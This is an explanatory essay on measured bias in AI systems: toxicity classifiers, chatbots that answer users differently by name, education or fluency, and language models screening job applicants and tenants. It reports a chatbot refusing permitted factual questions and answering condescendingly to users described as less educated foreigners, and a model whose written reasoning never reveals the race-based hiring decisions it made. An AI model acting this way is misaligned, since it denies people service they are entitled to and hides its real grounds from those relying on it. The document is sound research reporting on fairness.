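African American raters had about 40% higher odds than the comparison group of seeing a threat in a comment, so raters from a community are not simply more lenient. If outsiders both misread jokes and miss threats, lowering every score for comments about a group would leave its members less protected.

Even ideal raters could not remove the problem completely, because Perspective gives a greeting only one score, and the same greeting may be friendly between friends but insulting from a stranger.

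### From moderating comments to measuring politicians

Jigsaw trained Perspective to help with online comments, but researchers also used it as a measurement tool. Of the papers Hartmann and colleagues reviewed, 50 used it to measure online discussion, 61 to evaluate language models and 29 to filter text used to train them.

Some of the researchers wanted to measure political incivility, which differs from toxicity because a politician can call an opponent illegitimate in polite language. Gervais and colleagues (2025), whose results Hartmann and colleagues report, compared Perspective's scores with human judgements of tweets from members of Congress. The best F1 score at any threshold was 0.33. F1 combines the share of a tool's flags that are correct with the share of real cases it finds. A tool would score 0.33 if it flagged 100 tweets, 33 of them correctly, and missed 67 other uncivil tweets.

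An earlier study, *From Toxicity in Online Comments to Incivility in American News* (2021), compared Perspective's scores with human judgements of a month of broadcasts from three American news programmes. People saw significant differences in civility between the programmes, but Perspective's scores did not reliably distinguish them. The scores were especially noisy for speech that people judged civil or borderline, which researchers studying news programmes most need to measure.

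### When one tool filters and grades

Perspective's errors can spread further when developers use it on language models. Google and DeepMind have reported using it to remove toxic text from training data, and many researchers have used it to evaluate trained models.

An invented example shows how this hides errors. One developer deletes every training text that Perspective scores above 0.5. This removes abuse but also a lot of harmless African American English, so the resulting model, X, rarely writes in the dialect. Another developer has people who know the dialect check the text, keeps the harmless examples, and trains model Y on what remains. Each model then writes 1,000 replies, of which 20 are actually abusive.

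Perspective flags the 20 abusive replies from each model, plus 40 harmless replies in dialect from model Y, so the measured toxicity rates are 2% for X and 6% for Y. Yet model Y is no more abusive than X and probably understands more people. Raters who knew the dialect would not flag the 40 harmless replies. If the developer uses Perspective both to filter training data and to evaluate the models, the mistake that damaged model X's training data also makes X look better in the evaluation.

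Hartmann and colleagues argue that this has happened across the field, since influential benchmarks and training methods both relied on Perspective's labels. They base this on the literature and on reasoning about the process, and did not measure how much worse any particular model became. A developer that filters with Perspective but tests with human raters would avoid the circular part of the problem.

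### A benchmark that changed without notice

Jigsaw also retrained Perspective without always telling its users. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) measured the effect on RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of about 100,000 sentence openings used to test whether a language model will continue them with something toxic. The original scores dated from 2020 or earlier, and the team rescored the same text with Perspective in February 2023.

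The number of prompts classified as toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676. Pozzobon and colleagues report a 49% drop, although their own counts give 46%. The text of the prompts was the same, but about 10,000 changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way.

The change also affected comparisons between language models. HELM, a public benchmark, had used Perspective to rank 37 models by how often they produced toxic text. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same outputs, only about six months after HELM launched, 24 models changed places. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th to 23rd, where a lower rank means more toxic output.

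A researcher who compared a new model's score with an old model's published score could thus have mistaken a Perspective update for progress in making models less toxic. A website with a fixed threshold could have started publishing comments it would previously have held back.

A provider has good reasons to retrain a model, because slang changes and a bias ought to be fixed once it is found. But users couldn't stay on an old version or see which version had produced a score. Jigsaw announced some updates in an online group but said it could not announce them all. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend that benchmark organisers rescore a control set of texts whenever they add a model, and rescore every model if the control scores have changed. This takes little work, and a website could run the same check with a few hundred old comments.

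### What comes after Perspective

Perspective was a better service than this list of failures suggests. It was always free, so small publishers and poorly funded researchers could use it on a large scale. Jigsaw published more documentation than most commercial providers, reported the "gay man" problem itself and ran a public competition to reduce such bias. Hartmann and colleagues point out that this openness is one reason its failures are so well known, and that nobody can say whether less transparent competitors were better.

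Tonneau and colleagues (2025) tested hate speech detection on a representative sample of one day's tweets. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Perspective did very poorly on that sample but still outperformed the models that academics had built.

The replacements have some of the same weaknesses. Detoxify, a popular open model, was trained on data that Jigsaw released for its competitions, so it reflects Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. OpenAI's free moderation service uses 13 fixed categories, and OpenAI can change the model behind it without changing the name.

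Language models are more promising because a customer can write its own rules instead of accepting the provider's definition. For example, a later version of *Elite political incivility is rising across democracies* (2025) used GPT-4.1 in May 2026 to rate politicians' tweets from 0 to 3, under written instructions that separated criticism of a policy from contempt for an opponent. It used a fixed version of the model, so other researchers can repeat the measurement as long as OpenAI keeps that version available.

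Online communities can do something similar. In the forum thread *Discourse Google Perspective API*, a representative of Discourse, which makes forum software, says its customers now use a language model that does everything Perspective did and adapts to each community's peculiarities. The representative is describing the company's own product, and a user in the same thread complains that one such model is no longer good enough for their forum.

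Sabadin and colleagues, two of whom work for the company Tuteliq, tested five open moderation systems in 11 languages. Two of the systems were recent guard models, which are language models trained to detect harmful text. The test used pairs of similar-looking messages, only one of which was harmful. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system was worse than a native speaker at telling the two apart. More capable systems did better in nine of the languages but stayed close to chance in Arabic and in Hindi written with Latin letters, which widened the gap between the best-served and worst-served languages.

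They also found that the language a system handles worst can appear to be treated most fairly if the tester counts only the harmless messages the system wrongly flags. For example, a system that flags nothing in Arabic would never unfairly silence Arabic speakers, but it also wouldn't protect them from abuse.

Sabadin and colleagues did not give the systems a community's own rules, so their results don't show whether such rules would help. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 shows that language models can apply a tailored definition, but not yet that doing so makes them fairer to dialect speakers or minority communities. A convincing test would use messages labelled by members of the community, and count both the harmless posts the model flagged and the attacks it missed. Moderators would need to repeat the test whenever they reworded their rules or the provider changed the model.

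## Chatbots that answer the same question differently for different users

Unlike Perspective, which gives the same text the same score whoever wrote it, a chatbot can give two people different answers to an identical question. This happens partly because chatbots generate words with some randomness, and partly because the model's input may include clues about who is asking.

*First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024) defines first-person fairness as fair treatment of the user. Most earlier research was about third-person fairness, which is fairness to the people a system describes or ranks, such as job applicants. Suppose Lakisha asks a chatbot to write a reference letter for Emily. If the chatbot writes a weak letter because of Emily's name, it violates third-person fairness. It violates first-person fairness if the letter is weak because of Lakisha's name,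 since she has received worse service as the user, though Emily may still lose the job as a result.

Users can rarely tell when a chatbot gives them worse service than it gives others, because they see only their own answers. Detecting the difference requires someone who can pose as many different users and ask the same question each time.

### How a chatbot gets clues about its user

The most obvious clue a chatbot gets about who a user is is the user's name. Users type their names or paste in a CV, and Inflection's chatbot Pi asked every user for their name. ChatGPT's Memory feature saves facts from one chat for use in later ones, and its Custom Instructions feature lets users describe themselves. In 2024, ChatGPT had access to the user's name in about 15% of chats.

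People also unintentionally reveal things about themselves through their spelling, grammar, dialect or the language they write in. One prompt in a public collection of chats reads "I are to finish this. Give me grammar mistake", and most readers would guess that its author is still learning English.

A chatbot can make guesses about a user without being programmed to. A language model calculates each word of its answer from all the text it has received, so a name or a misspelling can shift the answer even if the model never produces an explicit guess about the user.

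### Swapping names on real prompts

Eloundou and colleagues worked at OpenAI, which gave them something outside researchers lack: about 1.1 million English prompts that paying ChatGPT users had typed in late 2023 and early January 2024. They removed personal details and tested six OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to o1-preview, in four steps:

1. They took the first message of a real chat. They could not replay the later messages, because those depended on what the chatbot had said.
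2. The model answered the message as if the user had a typically female name, such as Ashley, and again as if the user had a typically male one, such as Anthony.
3. Another model, GPT-4o, read both answers without knowing which was which. It had to decide whether giving one to a woman and the other to a man would be a harmful stereotype, and if so, which way round.
4. GPT-4o judged the pair again with the answers in the opposite order, to cancel out any preference for the one it read first.

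Hiding the names from GPT-4o was important because it classified almost any difference as a harmful stereotype when told which answer had gone to whom, and often did the same when the researchers switched the labels.

Chance was another problem. One real prompt asked for project ideas for "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. If a woman gets ideas for a nursery school and a man gets ideas for circuits, that looks like a stereotype, but the model might have given the opposite answers on another try. The researchers therefore subtracted the reversed cases:

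Net rate = share of pairs that fit a stereotype − share of pairs that fit it in reverse

Suppose a model interprets "ECE" as education for 60% of women and 40% of men. In a random pair of one woman and one man, the woman gets education and the man engineering 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the time, and the reverse happens 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of the time. The net rate is the difference, 20%, which equals the gap between 60% and 40%. If both groups got education half the time, each of these two outcomes would occur 25% of the time and the net rate would be zero.

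On randomly chosen chats, the net rate for gender was below 0.1% for every model. Of 66 common tasks, open-ended ones such as writing a story showed the most bias. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model, exceeded 2% on stories, while the others stayed below 1% on every task. GPT-4o's ratings of accuracy, clarity and other aspects of quality showed no significant difference by gender or race.

The study also gives evidence that reinforcement learning, a late stage of training that rewards a model for preferred answers, reduces this bias. Before this stage, GPT-4o mini answered "What is 44:4" by telling a user named "Melissa" about a ratio of adults to infants and one named "Anthony" about chromosomes in genetic algorithms. The finished model told both that 44 divided by 4 is 11. Across four models and a selection of tasks, the finished versions had roughly 3 to 12 times less bias.

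### Whether people agreed with the judge

Almost everything in the study depends on GPT-4o's judgement, so the researchers asked people to rate some of the same pairs. For gender, the two sets of ratings had a correlation of 0.86. Agreement was weaker for race:

| Comparison | Correlation between GPT-4o and people | Agreed on the direction of the stereotype |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 0.86 | 90% |
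| Asian and white names | 0.75 | 68% |
| Black and white names | 0.67 | 74% |
| Hispanic and white names | 0.34 | 42% |

GPT-4o, acting as the judge, generally found fewer racial stereotypes than gender stereotypes, but it may have missed some racial ones because it often disagreed with people about what counts as a racial stereotype. Judge models from other companies did not agree with people substantially more often.

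Even the gender check has a weakness. It used 50 pairs chosen to cover the whole range from strong stereotype to strong reverse stereotype, but in ordinary chats nearly every pair scores close to zero. A good correlation across the full range does not show how many of the rare bad cases the judge catches.

Eloundou and colleagues also used GPT-4o to look for differences too subtle to see in a single pair of answers. It judged the language of the answer to the woman simpler 52.1% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. People agreed with these judgments only moderately (a correlation of 0.48), so the researchers treat the results as a proof of concept.

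### How many people a tenth of a percent is

ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users when the study came out. In every 100 million chats, about 15 million would have included the user's name. A net rate of 0.1% would mean about 15,000 answers that reinforced a harmful stereotype because of the name. The true rates were below 0.1%, so 15,000 is an upper limit for every 100 million chats.

At the same rate, someone who started ten chats a day, all with her name attached, would get at most three or four such answers a year and would have no way of recognising them. Most would probably do her no harm. The larger worry is the combined effect if a service used by much of the population slightly favours one kind of story for girls and another for boys.

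The average also includes many requests, such as debugging code, that leave no room for stereotypes. The rate for stories is more relevant to a customer building a storytelling app, and it can be many times the overall rate.

### OpenAI's later results

OpenAI has kept a version of the test and reports the results in system cards, the safety documents it publishes with its models. In the card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI gives these scores, where lower is better:

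| GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0128 | 0.0100 | 0.0088 | 0.0112 |

The differences are small, and OpenAI considers GPT-5.5 to be on a par with GPT-5.1, so there is no clear trend.

These scores appear to be proportions. If so, they are about 1%, or ten times the limit reported in 2024. That doesn't mean the newer models are more biased, because the test has changed. The user now gives their name just before making a request. OpenAI also chose more than 600 prompts on which GPT-4o mini had shown a lot of bias. It considers them about ten times as hard as ordinary prompts, so it divides the result by ten. Before this division, GPT-5.5's score was about 11%.

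Dividing by ten is a crude correction, and prompts that exposed bias in GPT-4o mini may not expose biases in newer models. OpenAI used the same test for GPT-5.6, with GPT-4o still as the judge. The test compares only typically male and typically female names, so a good score is no evidence of fairness across race, age, education or fluency.

### Users described as less educated or less fluent

In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) tested whether a user's education, English fluency and country of origin affect how accurately chatbots answer. They put a short description of the user before multiple-choice questions and counted the correct answers. The questions were 1,000 from science exams and 817 from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. They tested the 2024 versions of GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude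 Opus and Meta's Llama 3 8B, a much smaller model.

One description introduces Jimmy from a small town in Texas, who "didn't get much schoolin'". Another introduces Alexei from a Russian village, who writes "I speak English but not fancy, yes?" In one experiment, the researchers wrote pairs of descriptions with the same hobbies and interests and very similar wording, so that only education differed within each pair. These are the results on the science questions:

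| Correct answers | GPT-4 | Claude Opus | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No description | 96.2% | 95.6% | 88.7% |
| American, highly educated | 95.4% | 94.1% | 67.4% |
| Iranian, highly educated | 96.0% | 94.8% | 77.0% |
| American, less educated | 96.2% | 91.7% | 74.3% |
| Iranian, less educated | 95.4% | 69.3% | 66.0% |

Claude's accuracy fell by 26 percentage points when the user was a less educated Iranian. It hardly changed for a highly educated Iranian and fell by about 4 points for a less educated American. Testing each trait alone would have missed most of the problem, as with the darker-skinned women in Gender Shades.

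Refusals followed the same pattern. Averaged over both sets of questions, Claude declined to answer less educated foreigners 10.9% of the time, compared with 3.6% when there was no user description, 3.0% for less educated Americans and 3.8% for highly educated foreigners. It refused to tell Alexei which type of bomb releases an unusually large share of its energy as heat, though it answered "nuclear" when there was no description. It also declined a question about ovulation and suggested discussing fishing or old cars instead. In both cases, the model had the information but failed to share it.

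The results for Llama don't support the same conclusion. Its accuracy fell sharply for every user described in the table, and it was lower for the highly educated American than for the less educated one. In another experiment, which used descriptions adapted from real PhD students' web pages, Llama scored 89% to 90% for highly educated Americans. Two ways of describing the same kind of person produced scores about 22 points apart, while the largest gap between any two described users in the table is 11 points. On TruthfulQA, Llama was more accurate for the less educated Iranian than with no description (50% against 44%).

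Claude's result depends less on which descriptions were used. With a different set, Claude still scored only about 80% for less educated Iranians on the science questions, while GPT-4 scored between 93% and 94% for less educated users, a drop of 2 to 3 points.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that training may be partly to blame. Human raters who know little about a subject may reward answers that confirm what they already believe, which could teach a model to give less accurate answers to people who seem uninformed. The researchers did not test this explanation.

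### Why the two studies disagree

OpenAI's researchers found no difference in answer quality between users, while Poole-Dayan and colleagues found large ones. The studies disagree partly because they tested different models. OpenAI tested only its own, and GPT-4, the OpenAI model in the other study, had the smallest gaps.

The descriptions also give the model much more information about a person than a first name does, which is only a weak hint. They state the person's country, schooling and hobbies, often in broken English.

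OpenAI also instructed ChatGPT's models to give such clues little weight. When a user filled in Custom Instructions, its software sent the profile with a note that it was irrelevant to 99% of requests and that the model should acknowledge it only when a request was directly related. Poole-Dayan and colleagues sent their descriptions through the providers' APIs with only an instruction to pick one of the answer choices. Many API customers are in the same position, because a company that adds stored user profiles to each request has to write its own warning and may not think to do so. Neither study compared answers with and without such a warning, so how much it helps is unknown.

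Finally, the studies measured different things. With a graded question, a wrong answer is immediately clear. In open chat, OpenAI had to rely on GPT-4o to rate accuracy, and its ratings might not reflect facts that the chatbot left out.

Each design can find problems that the other misses. Swapping names on real prompts tests requests that people actually make, but it leaves the rest of the message unchanged. A prompt containing "I are to finish this" has the same grammar whether its author is called Ashley or Anthony, so the test can't detect worse service for people who are still learning English. OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT*, a summary of the study, acknowledges that information other than names probably matters too.

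Both studies also used only English prompts. The moderation systems that Sabadin and colleagues tested performed close to chance in Arabic, so results in English may not apply to people who write in other languages. Comparing languages is harder than comparing names because researchers have to translate the question, and a poor translation can cause differences that look like bias.

### What invented users cannot show

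Researchers often use invented users because they are cheap, involve no private data, and can be made to differ in only one detail, so that any difference in the answers must come from that detail or from chance. But few people begin a factual question with a paragraph about their background. Poole-Dayan and colleagues say that their setup is unusual and that their user descriptions, many of them written by a language model, may be caricatures that exaggerate the effect.

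In some replies, Claude seems to be playing the user instead of talking to him. Asked how to beat inflation, it answered, "In my village, we do not worry about such complicated money matters." It may have taken the unexplained description of the user as a part to act, and then declined to answer because the character wouldn't know. Poole-Dayan and colleagues classed such language as condescending or mocking, a category they found in about 44% of the refusals to less educated users that they examined. A real user could reasonably feel insulted. But if the model was acting, a clear label such as "this is the person you are helping" might prevent much of it.

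SmarterArticles' *Same Question, Smaller Answer* (2026), a blog essay, describes a study in which Choukhmane and colleagues had 1,000 American adults write about their finances and ask for advice. The researchers gave these prompts mainly to GPT-5.2 and simulated what would happen if people followed the advice for life. Most would move closer to what economists recommend.

The disadvantage of using real prompts is that they differ in many ways at once. If women get more cautious advice than men, that may be because the women described smaller savings. A researcher can combine the methods by collecting real prompts and changing one detail in each, as Eloundou and colleagues did with names.

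### Guessing what an Indian saver owns

Mahajan (2026), in *The Indian Financial Automated Advice Bias (IFAAB) Dataset*, studied what a model assumes when users leave out information. She collected 31,734 responses from GPT-4o to requests for financial advice from fictional Indians. The request stayed the same while details such as gender, caste, education and district changed. Mahajan didn't tell the model how much money these people had, but asked it to estimate their wealth, income and savings before and after following its advice.

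| Average estimate | Men | Women | Gap in rupees | Gap in percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the advice | ₹264,700 | ₹165,400 | ₹99,300 | 60% |
| After the advice | ₹386,900 | ₹263,600 | ₹123,300 | 47% |

The advice appears to narrow the gap in percentage terms but widen it in rupees. Neither figure shows what would happen to real people, because GPT-4o made up every amount.

According to SmarterArticles, chatbots more often advised men to invest, network and start a business, and women to save, join self-help groups and work from home. GPT-4o told one man to start a monthly investment in a mutual fund, but suggested a bank deposit or a post office savings scheme to a comparable woman.

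Both suggestions are sensible, but they can lead to very different savings over time. Suppose two people each save ₹1,000 a month for 30 years, one in a fund that earns 10% a year and the other in a deposit that earns 6%. The fund grows to about ₹2.26 million and the deposit to about ₹1 million. The fund might lose money, so the deposit could be right for someone with no reserves, but GPT-4o had no evidence that the woman had smaller reserves than the man.

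Adding the person's district to the request reduced the gap after advice to 7.9%. Mahajan suggests that without this information the model used gender as a rough guide to wealth. The size of the bias therefore depends on what else the user mentions, and a real user would often mention her income.

These results come from one model that OpenAI released in 2024, and they may not apply to others. SmarterArticles also cites a 2026 paper by Foltyn and Olsson, who found an average gender gap of 1.8 percentage points in the portion of savings that 33 language models recommended investing in stocks. That is a different measure, but it suggests the typical effect on investment advice is much smaller than a 60% gap in assumed wealth.

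### Harsher answers for men

Some biases work against men. *Harsher on Male?* (2026) describes GAMA-Bench, a set of prompts in which users describe their own bad behaviour in a private or public conflict. Each prompt has a male and a female version that are otherwise the same. The models tended to blame the men and talk about punishment, but gave the women more sympathetic explanations and used more therapist-like language with them. This happened even when a model condemned the behaviour in both versions, so a test that recorded only the verdict would have missed it.

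*Language Models Show a "Women-Are-Wonderful" Effect in Blame Attribution* (2026) separates the gender of the person being judged from that of the other person in the conflict. Across 11,270 conflicts, the four models tested were more lenient towards women who had done something questionable. But the other person's gender had an effect roughly 3 to 11 times as large, and the models judged the same conduct more severely when it affected a woman. A test that swapped only the user's name would therefore have detected only the smaller effect.

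Such findings, even taken together, do not show that chatbots are unfair to everybody. *GenderBench* (2025), a collection of 14 tests of gender bias, warns that researchers in this field probably publish experiments that find a difference between men and women more readily than experiments that find none.

### When a different answer is right

If the aim were to give everyone the same answer, training would be simple, but the aim would be wrong. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, point out that fair treatment sometimes requires telling groups apart. If a young American asks whether he could be drafted into the army, the answer depends on his sex, because American conscription law applies only to men. They divide tests of this ability into three kinds, each of which suggests a different rule for chatbots:

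- *Descriptive* tests are about facts, such as who is subject to the draft. The model should give the correct answer for the user's group, and a tester can check it against the law.
- *Normative* tests are about values. Wang and colleagues give the example that calling a Muslim person a terrorist may do more harm than calling a girl one. People can reasonably disagree, so someone has to choose the standard, and a customer may want a different one from the provider's.
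- *Correlation* tests are about associations that hold for a group but not for every member. On average, Indian women may well have less money than Indian men, but this woman may not.

Most of the unfair answers described above treat a correlation as a fact about the user. Unlike a face-matching service or a toxicity score, a chatbot can ask the user for the fact instead. One question about income would give it more useful information than the user's gender, caste and district combined.

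How a chatbot explains something is also a separate issue from what it is willing to explain. Someone who writes in hesitant English may appreciate short sentences, but she needs the same facts as anyone else. If she asks when ovulation usually occurs, the correct answer is the same regardless of her education.

Providers sometimes treat users differently on purpose. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that the model follows stricter rules on subjects such as sexual content and dangerous activities when the user is under 18, or when OpenAI predicts that the user is. The fairness of this policy depends partly on how often the prediction is wrong, and for whom. If OpenAI mistook adults who write simple or non-native English for teenagers more often than it mistook other adults, those adults would more often get a restricted service for no good reason.

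### Why training models to ignore groups can backfire

Wang and colleagues wrote 16,000 questions to measure what they call difference awareness, and tested ten models on them. They found that it is a separate dimension of fairness, and warn that existing methods of reducing bias may reduce difference awareness.

A test that counts differences between answers can miss cases where users should have been answered differently. In a hypothetical test, each of 100 questions is asked once as a man and once as a woman. The answers should be the same for 90 questions and differ for the other ten, which concern matters such as pregnancy or conscription. Model A gives identical answers every time. Model B gives different answers to those ten questions, but also to three of the others. The test therefore finds no differences in model A and 13 in model B, even though model A handled ten questions wrongly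 and model B only three. A provider that trained its models to do well on this test would push them toward model A's behavior.

OpenAI's name test mostly avoids treating every difference between answers as unfair, because its judge flags only harmful stereotypes. A model could still get a perfect score by ignoring everything about the user, so the test needs to be paired with one that checks whether the model adapts when it should.

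Some evidence suggests that models already have the knowledge they need for this. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) proposes that they fall back on equal treatment as a shortcut because they have to identify a relevant difference and decide what follows from it at the same time. Its remedy is to have the model first work out which differences between the groups matter in the context, and then make the decision. On four sets of questions and ten models, this two-step method did significantly better than asking for the answer directly.

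If the method works outside these tests, customers could use it without waiting for a provider to retrain the model. They would also need to check it on questions where group membership is irrelevant, since a model told to look for differences may find some that don't matter.

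## Language models that screen job applicants and tenants

Job applicants usually can't rephrase a question to get a better answer, as chatbot users can, because the employer is the one using the model. They may never learn that a model read their application.

An employer can turn a general language model into a screener in an afternoon. The employer writes a prompt telling the model to act as a recruiter, adds the job description and feeds in the résumés one at a time. For each résumé, the model returns either a yes or no to an interview or a score, for which the employer chooses a cut-off. A landlord could do the same with rental enquiries. The provider has to assume that a model that treated groups alike in the provider's own tests will also do so with any customer's prompt.

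### A neutral model and a company's careers page

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) showed that this assumption fails easily. The researchers changed the names on 111 real résumés of IT workers so that the same résumé seemed to come from a Black or a white candidate, or from a man or a woman. They then had models decide whether to offer an interview. Every prompt included one of four warnings against discrimination, and the figures below are averages over the four unless stated otherwise.

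With a simple prompt, four open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) had race gaps of about 2 percentage points or less. The researchers then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its public careers page, as a real employer might. With Meta's details, the gap for Mistral Small, one of the four, rose from 2 points to 11. Three commercial models, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men, though the gender gaps were generally smaller.

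The gaps also appeared and disappeared with small changes to the prompt. When the researchers asked the commercial models to reason before answering, the gap under Meta's description disappeared. It returned when they added an instruction to accept only candidates in the top 10%. A model given one résumé at a time has to estimate what a top-10% candidate looks like. Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly everyone, so the researchers used an older Claude model for that test.

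Nobody knows why the company details had this effect. The researchers suspected Meta's language about diversity, but removing it barely changed the gaps. In one set-up, Claude 4 Sonnet's decision on 63 résumés depended on the name, but its written reasoning never mentioned race or gender, so an employer would not have noticed the bias by reading the reasons for each rejection.

Deleting names from résumés may not stop models from treating candidates differently by race. The researchers added an alumni group to anonymous résumés, from either a historically Black college, such as Howard or Morehouse, or a mostly white one, such as Georgetown or Emory. Models favoured the candidates linked to the Black colleges. A college also signals prestige and region, so this result is weaker evidence about the effect of race than results from tests that varied names.

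A clean result from a provider's single pre-release test covers only the prompt in that test. Three company descriptions, two answer formats, four warnings and the presence or absence of the top-10% rule make 48 prompts, and the gap reached 15 points for some combinations. This study also left out the detailed job descriptions that real employers use. Customers will write thousands more prompts, which the provider can't test in full, but it could give customers the paired résumés so they can run the test inside their own prompts.

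### Why some tests favour white candidates

Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, found the opposite bias, in favour of white-associated names. In retrieval, a model converts the job description and each résumé into lists of numbers. The software then ranks the résumés by how close their numbers are to the job's, without asking the model for a decision.

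An employer might use retrieval to pick 200 résumés out of 5,000, then a chat model to choose 20 of those for interview. Opposite biases in the two steps would not simply cancel out, because a Black candidate ranked 210th in the first step never reaches the model that might have favoured her.

A model's generation may also matter. Of the thirteen models in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026), GPT-3.5 Turbo, one of the oldest, was the only one that favoured white candidates and the only one that favoured men. It approved only the man in 1,750 pairs and only the woman in 827, a gap of 1.9 percentage points. Claude 3 Haiku favoured women by 5.8 points, while GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash had no measurable gender gap. The paper suggests that alignment training, which providers use to shape a model's behaviour, has moved preferences towards women and minority candidates together.

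Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) checked the explanation more directly in *Monocultural Biases* by comparing ten open-weight models before and after this later training. They generated pairs of candidates for 76 graduate occupations, then varied the name and graduation year of one candidate in each pair. Their results on race support the explanation only weakly. Two models, Gemma 3 and Granite 4, were about 7 points less likely to choose Black applicants before the training and roughly neutral after it. Without those two, the average shift was close to zero.

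Gemma 3's treatment of race also depended on the task. It was neutral on race when Bone and colleagues asked it to choose between two people, but favoured Black candidates when Karvonen and Marks gave it one résumé and a company description.

The change in age bias was more consistent. Eight of the ten models became less favorable to older applicants after the later training, and all ten ended up 1.2 to 12.7 points less likely to choose them. Karvonen and Marks did not test for age bias, and OpenAI's name test does not cover it either. A provider that checked only for race and gender bias would have missed the bias that was most consistent across these models.

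Comparing groups only with each other can also miss differences in how a model treats named and anonymous applicants. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) included résumés with no name. One Gemini model gave an underqualified candidate lower marks when the résumé had a man's or a woman's name than when it had none. A test that only compared men with women might have found no difference, but an employer using the model's marks would have treated named and anonymous applicants differently.

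### Warnings in the prompt and edits inside the model

The easiest fix is to add a warning to the prompt. Karvonen and Marks tried four, ranging from a short reminder of discrimination law to a detailed statement of fair-hiring principles. The customer only has to add a few words and can do so with any provider's model, but the warning works only if the model follows it. The warnings brought the gaps close to zero under simple prompts, but the larger gaps under realistic prompts all appeared with the warnings in place.

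The researchers then tried editing the model's internal representations. As a language model reads, each of its layers represents every piece of text as a long list of numbers. The edit has four steps:

1. Run the model on invented texts about two groups, such as Black and white people, and average the numbers for each group.
2. Subtract one average from the other. After some rescaling, the result is a direction along which the model's numbers tend to move when the person's race changes.
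3. Find the midpoint between the two groups along that direction.
4. While the model reads a real résumé, shift its numbers to the midpoint along that direction and leave everything else alone.

If v is the model's list of numbers, u is the direction (scaled to length 1), ⟨v, u⟩ is how far v lies along u, and b is the midpoint, the edited list is:

v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b)u

In an invented example, Black candidates average 2 along this direction and white candidates average 4, so the midpoint is 3. The edit subtracts 1.2 from a résumé at 4.2 and adds 1.1 to one at 1.9. Both résumés end up at 3, so the model can no longer use this direction to tell them apart.

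The edit reduced every gap to below 2.5 points, and most to below 1. It also worked on the college affiliations, even though the researchers had found the direction using other texts. To see what it cost, they gave the models MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects:

| MMLU score | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% |
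| Gemma 3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% |

On this evidence, the edit is clearly the better fix, but most customers can't use it. It requires access to the model's internals, which companies that rent a commercial model through an API do not have.

Offering the edit as a setting for hiring customers would make more sense than applying it for everyone, because customers such as clinics need the model to take sex into account. MMLU is not designed to measure whether the edit harms that ability. The edit would also need a separate direction for each characteristic. Karvonen and Marks covered only race (Black and white) and sex (male and female), so their version would not help an employer worried about age bias.

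### Dialect in a rental enquiry

Smith (2026), in *Studying covert dialect bias of large language models*, recounts telephone experiments in the United States from the late 1990s onwards in which landlords offered callers who sounded Black fewer viewings and less information, often before asking about their income.

Chowdhury Abdullah and Rita Orji of Dalhousie University tested whether language models make similar judgements about written English. Their paper, *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions of Large Language Models*, won a best paper award at AIES 2026, a conference on AI and ethics. They created 260 sets of sentences, each expressing the same meaning in four varieties of English. They then had ten open-weight models assess the writer as a possible tenant, neighbour and roommate, to see whether bias changes as the relationship becomes closer.

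The researchers measured the probability that a model assigned to words such as "reliable" or "shady" as descriptions of the speaker, rather than simply asking the model for a verdict. A model could write the same polite reply to all four versions and still associate one of them with untrustworthy people. Dalhousie News' *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (2026) reports that the study produced over half a million scores and that models can associate different dialects with different stereotypes.

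The choice of varieties addresses a weakness in earlier research, which compared only the first two in this table:

| Variety | Race usually associated with its speakers | Prestige |
|---|---|---|
| Standard American English | White | High |
| African American English | Black | Low |
| Nigerian Standard English | Black | High in Nigeria |
| Nigerian Pidgin | Black | Low |

Standard American English and African American English differ in both prestige and the race associated with them, so a model's harsher judgement of African American English could come from either. Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin differ in prestige but not in race. A model that reacted only to race would judge the two Nigerian varieties alike, and both less favourably than Standard American English. A model that reacted only to prestige would judge Nigerian Standard English about as favourably as Standard American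 English, and Pidgin less favourably.

The separation isn't perfect, because a model trained mostly on American and British text may not favor a variety that is prestigious in Lagos. Agbeleoba, in *Cultural Identity and Technological Representation in Nigerian News Casting*, found that GPT-4 rated news texts in Nigerian English as less professional and described local features as informalities or errors. A low score for Nigerian Standard English could therefore reflect race, nationality or the model's unfamiliarity with the variety. Comparing Nigerian Standard English with Pidgin reduces this problem, though Pidgin also differs more from most of a model's training text.

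A change in word probabilities harms a tenant only if it changes a decision. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) found that every model tested associated dialect speakers with negative adjectives and showed the same bias in its decisions. Telling a model that someone spoke a dialect increased the bias more than showing it text in the dialect.

To avoid bias against dialect speakers, a landlord could have the model or a person copy the applicant's income, references and moving date into a form, and then judge only the form. Copying mistakes could still affect dialect speakers more often, but those mistakes are easier to check than an impression of someone's character.

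### Ten employers and one screener

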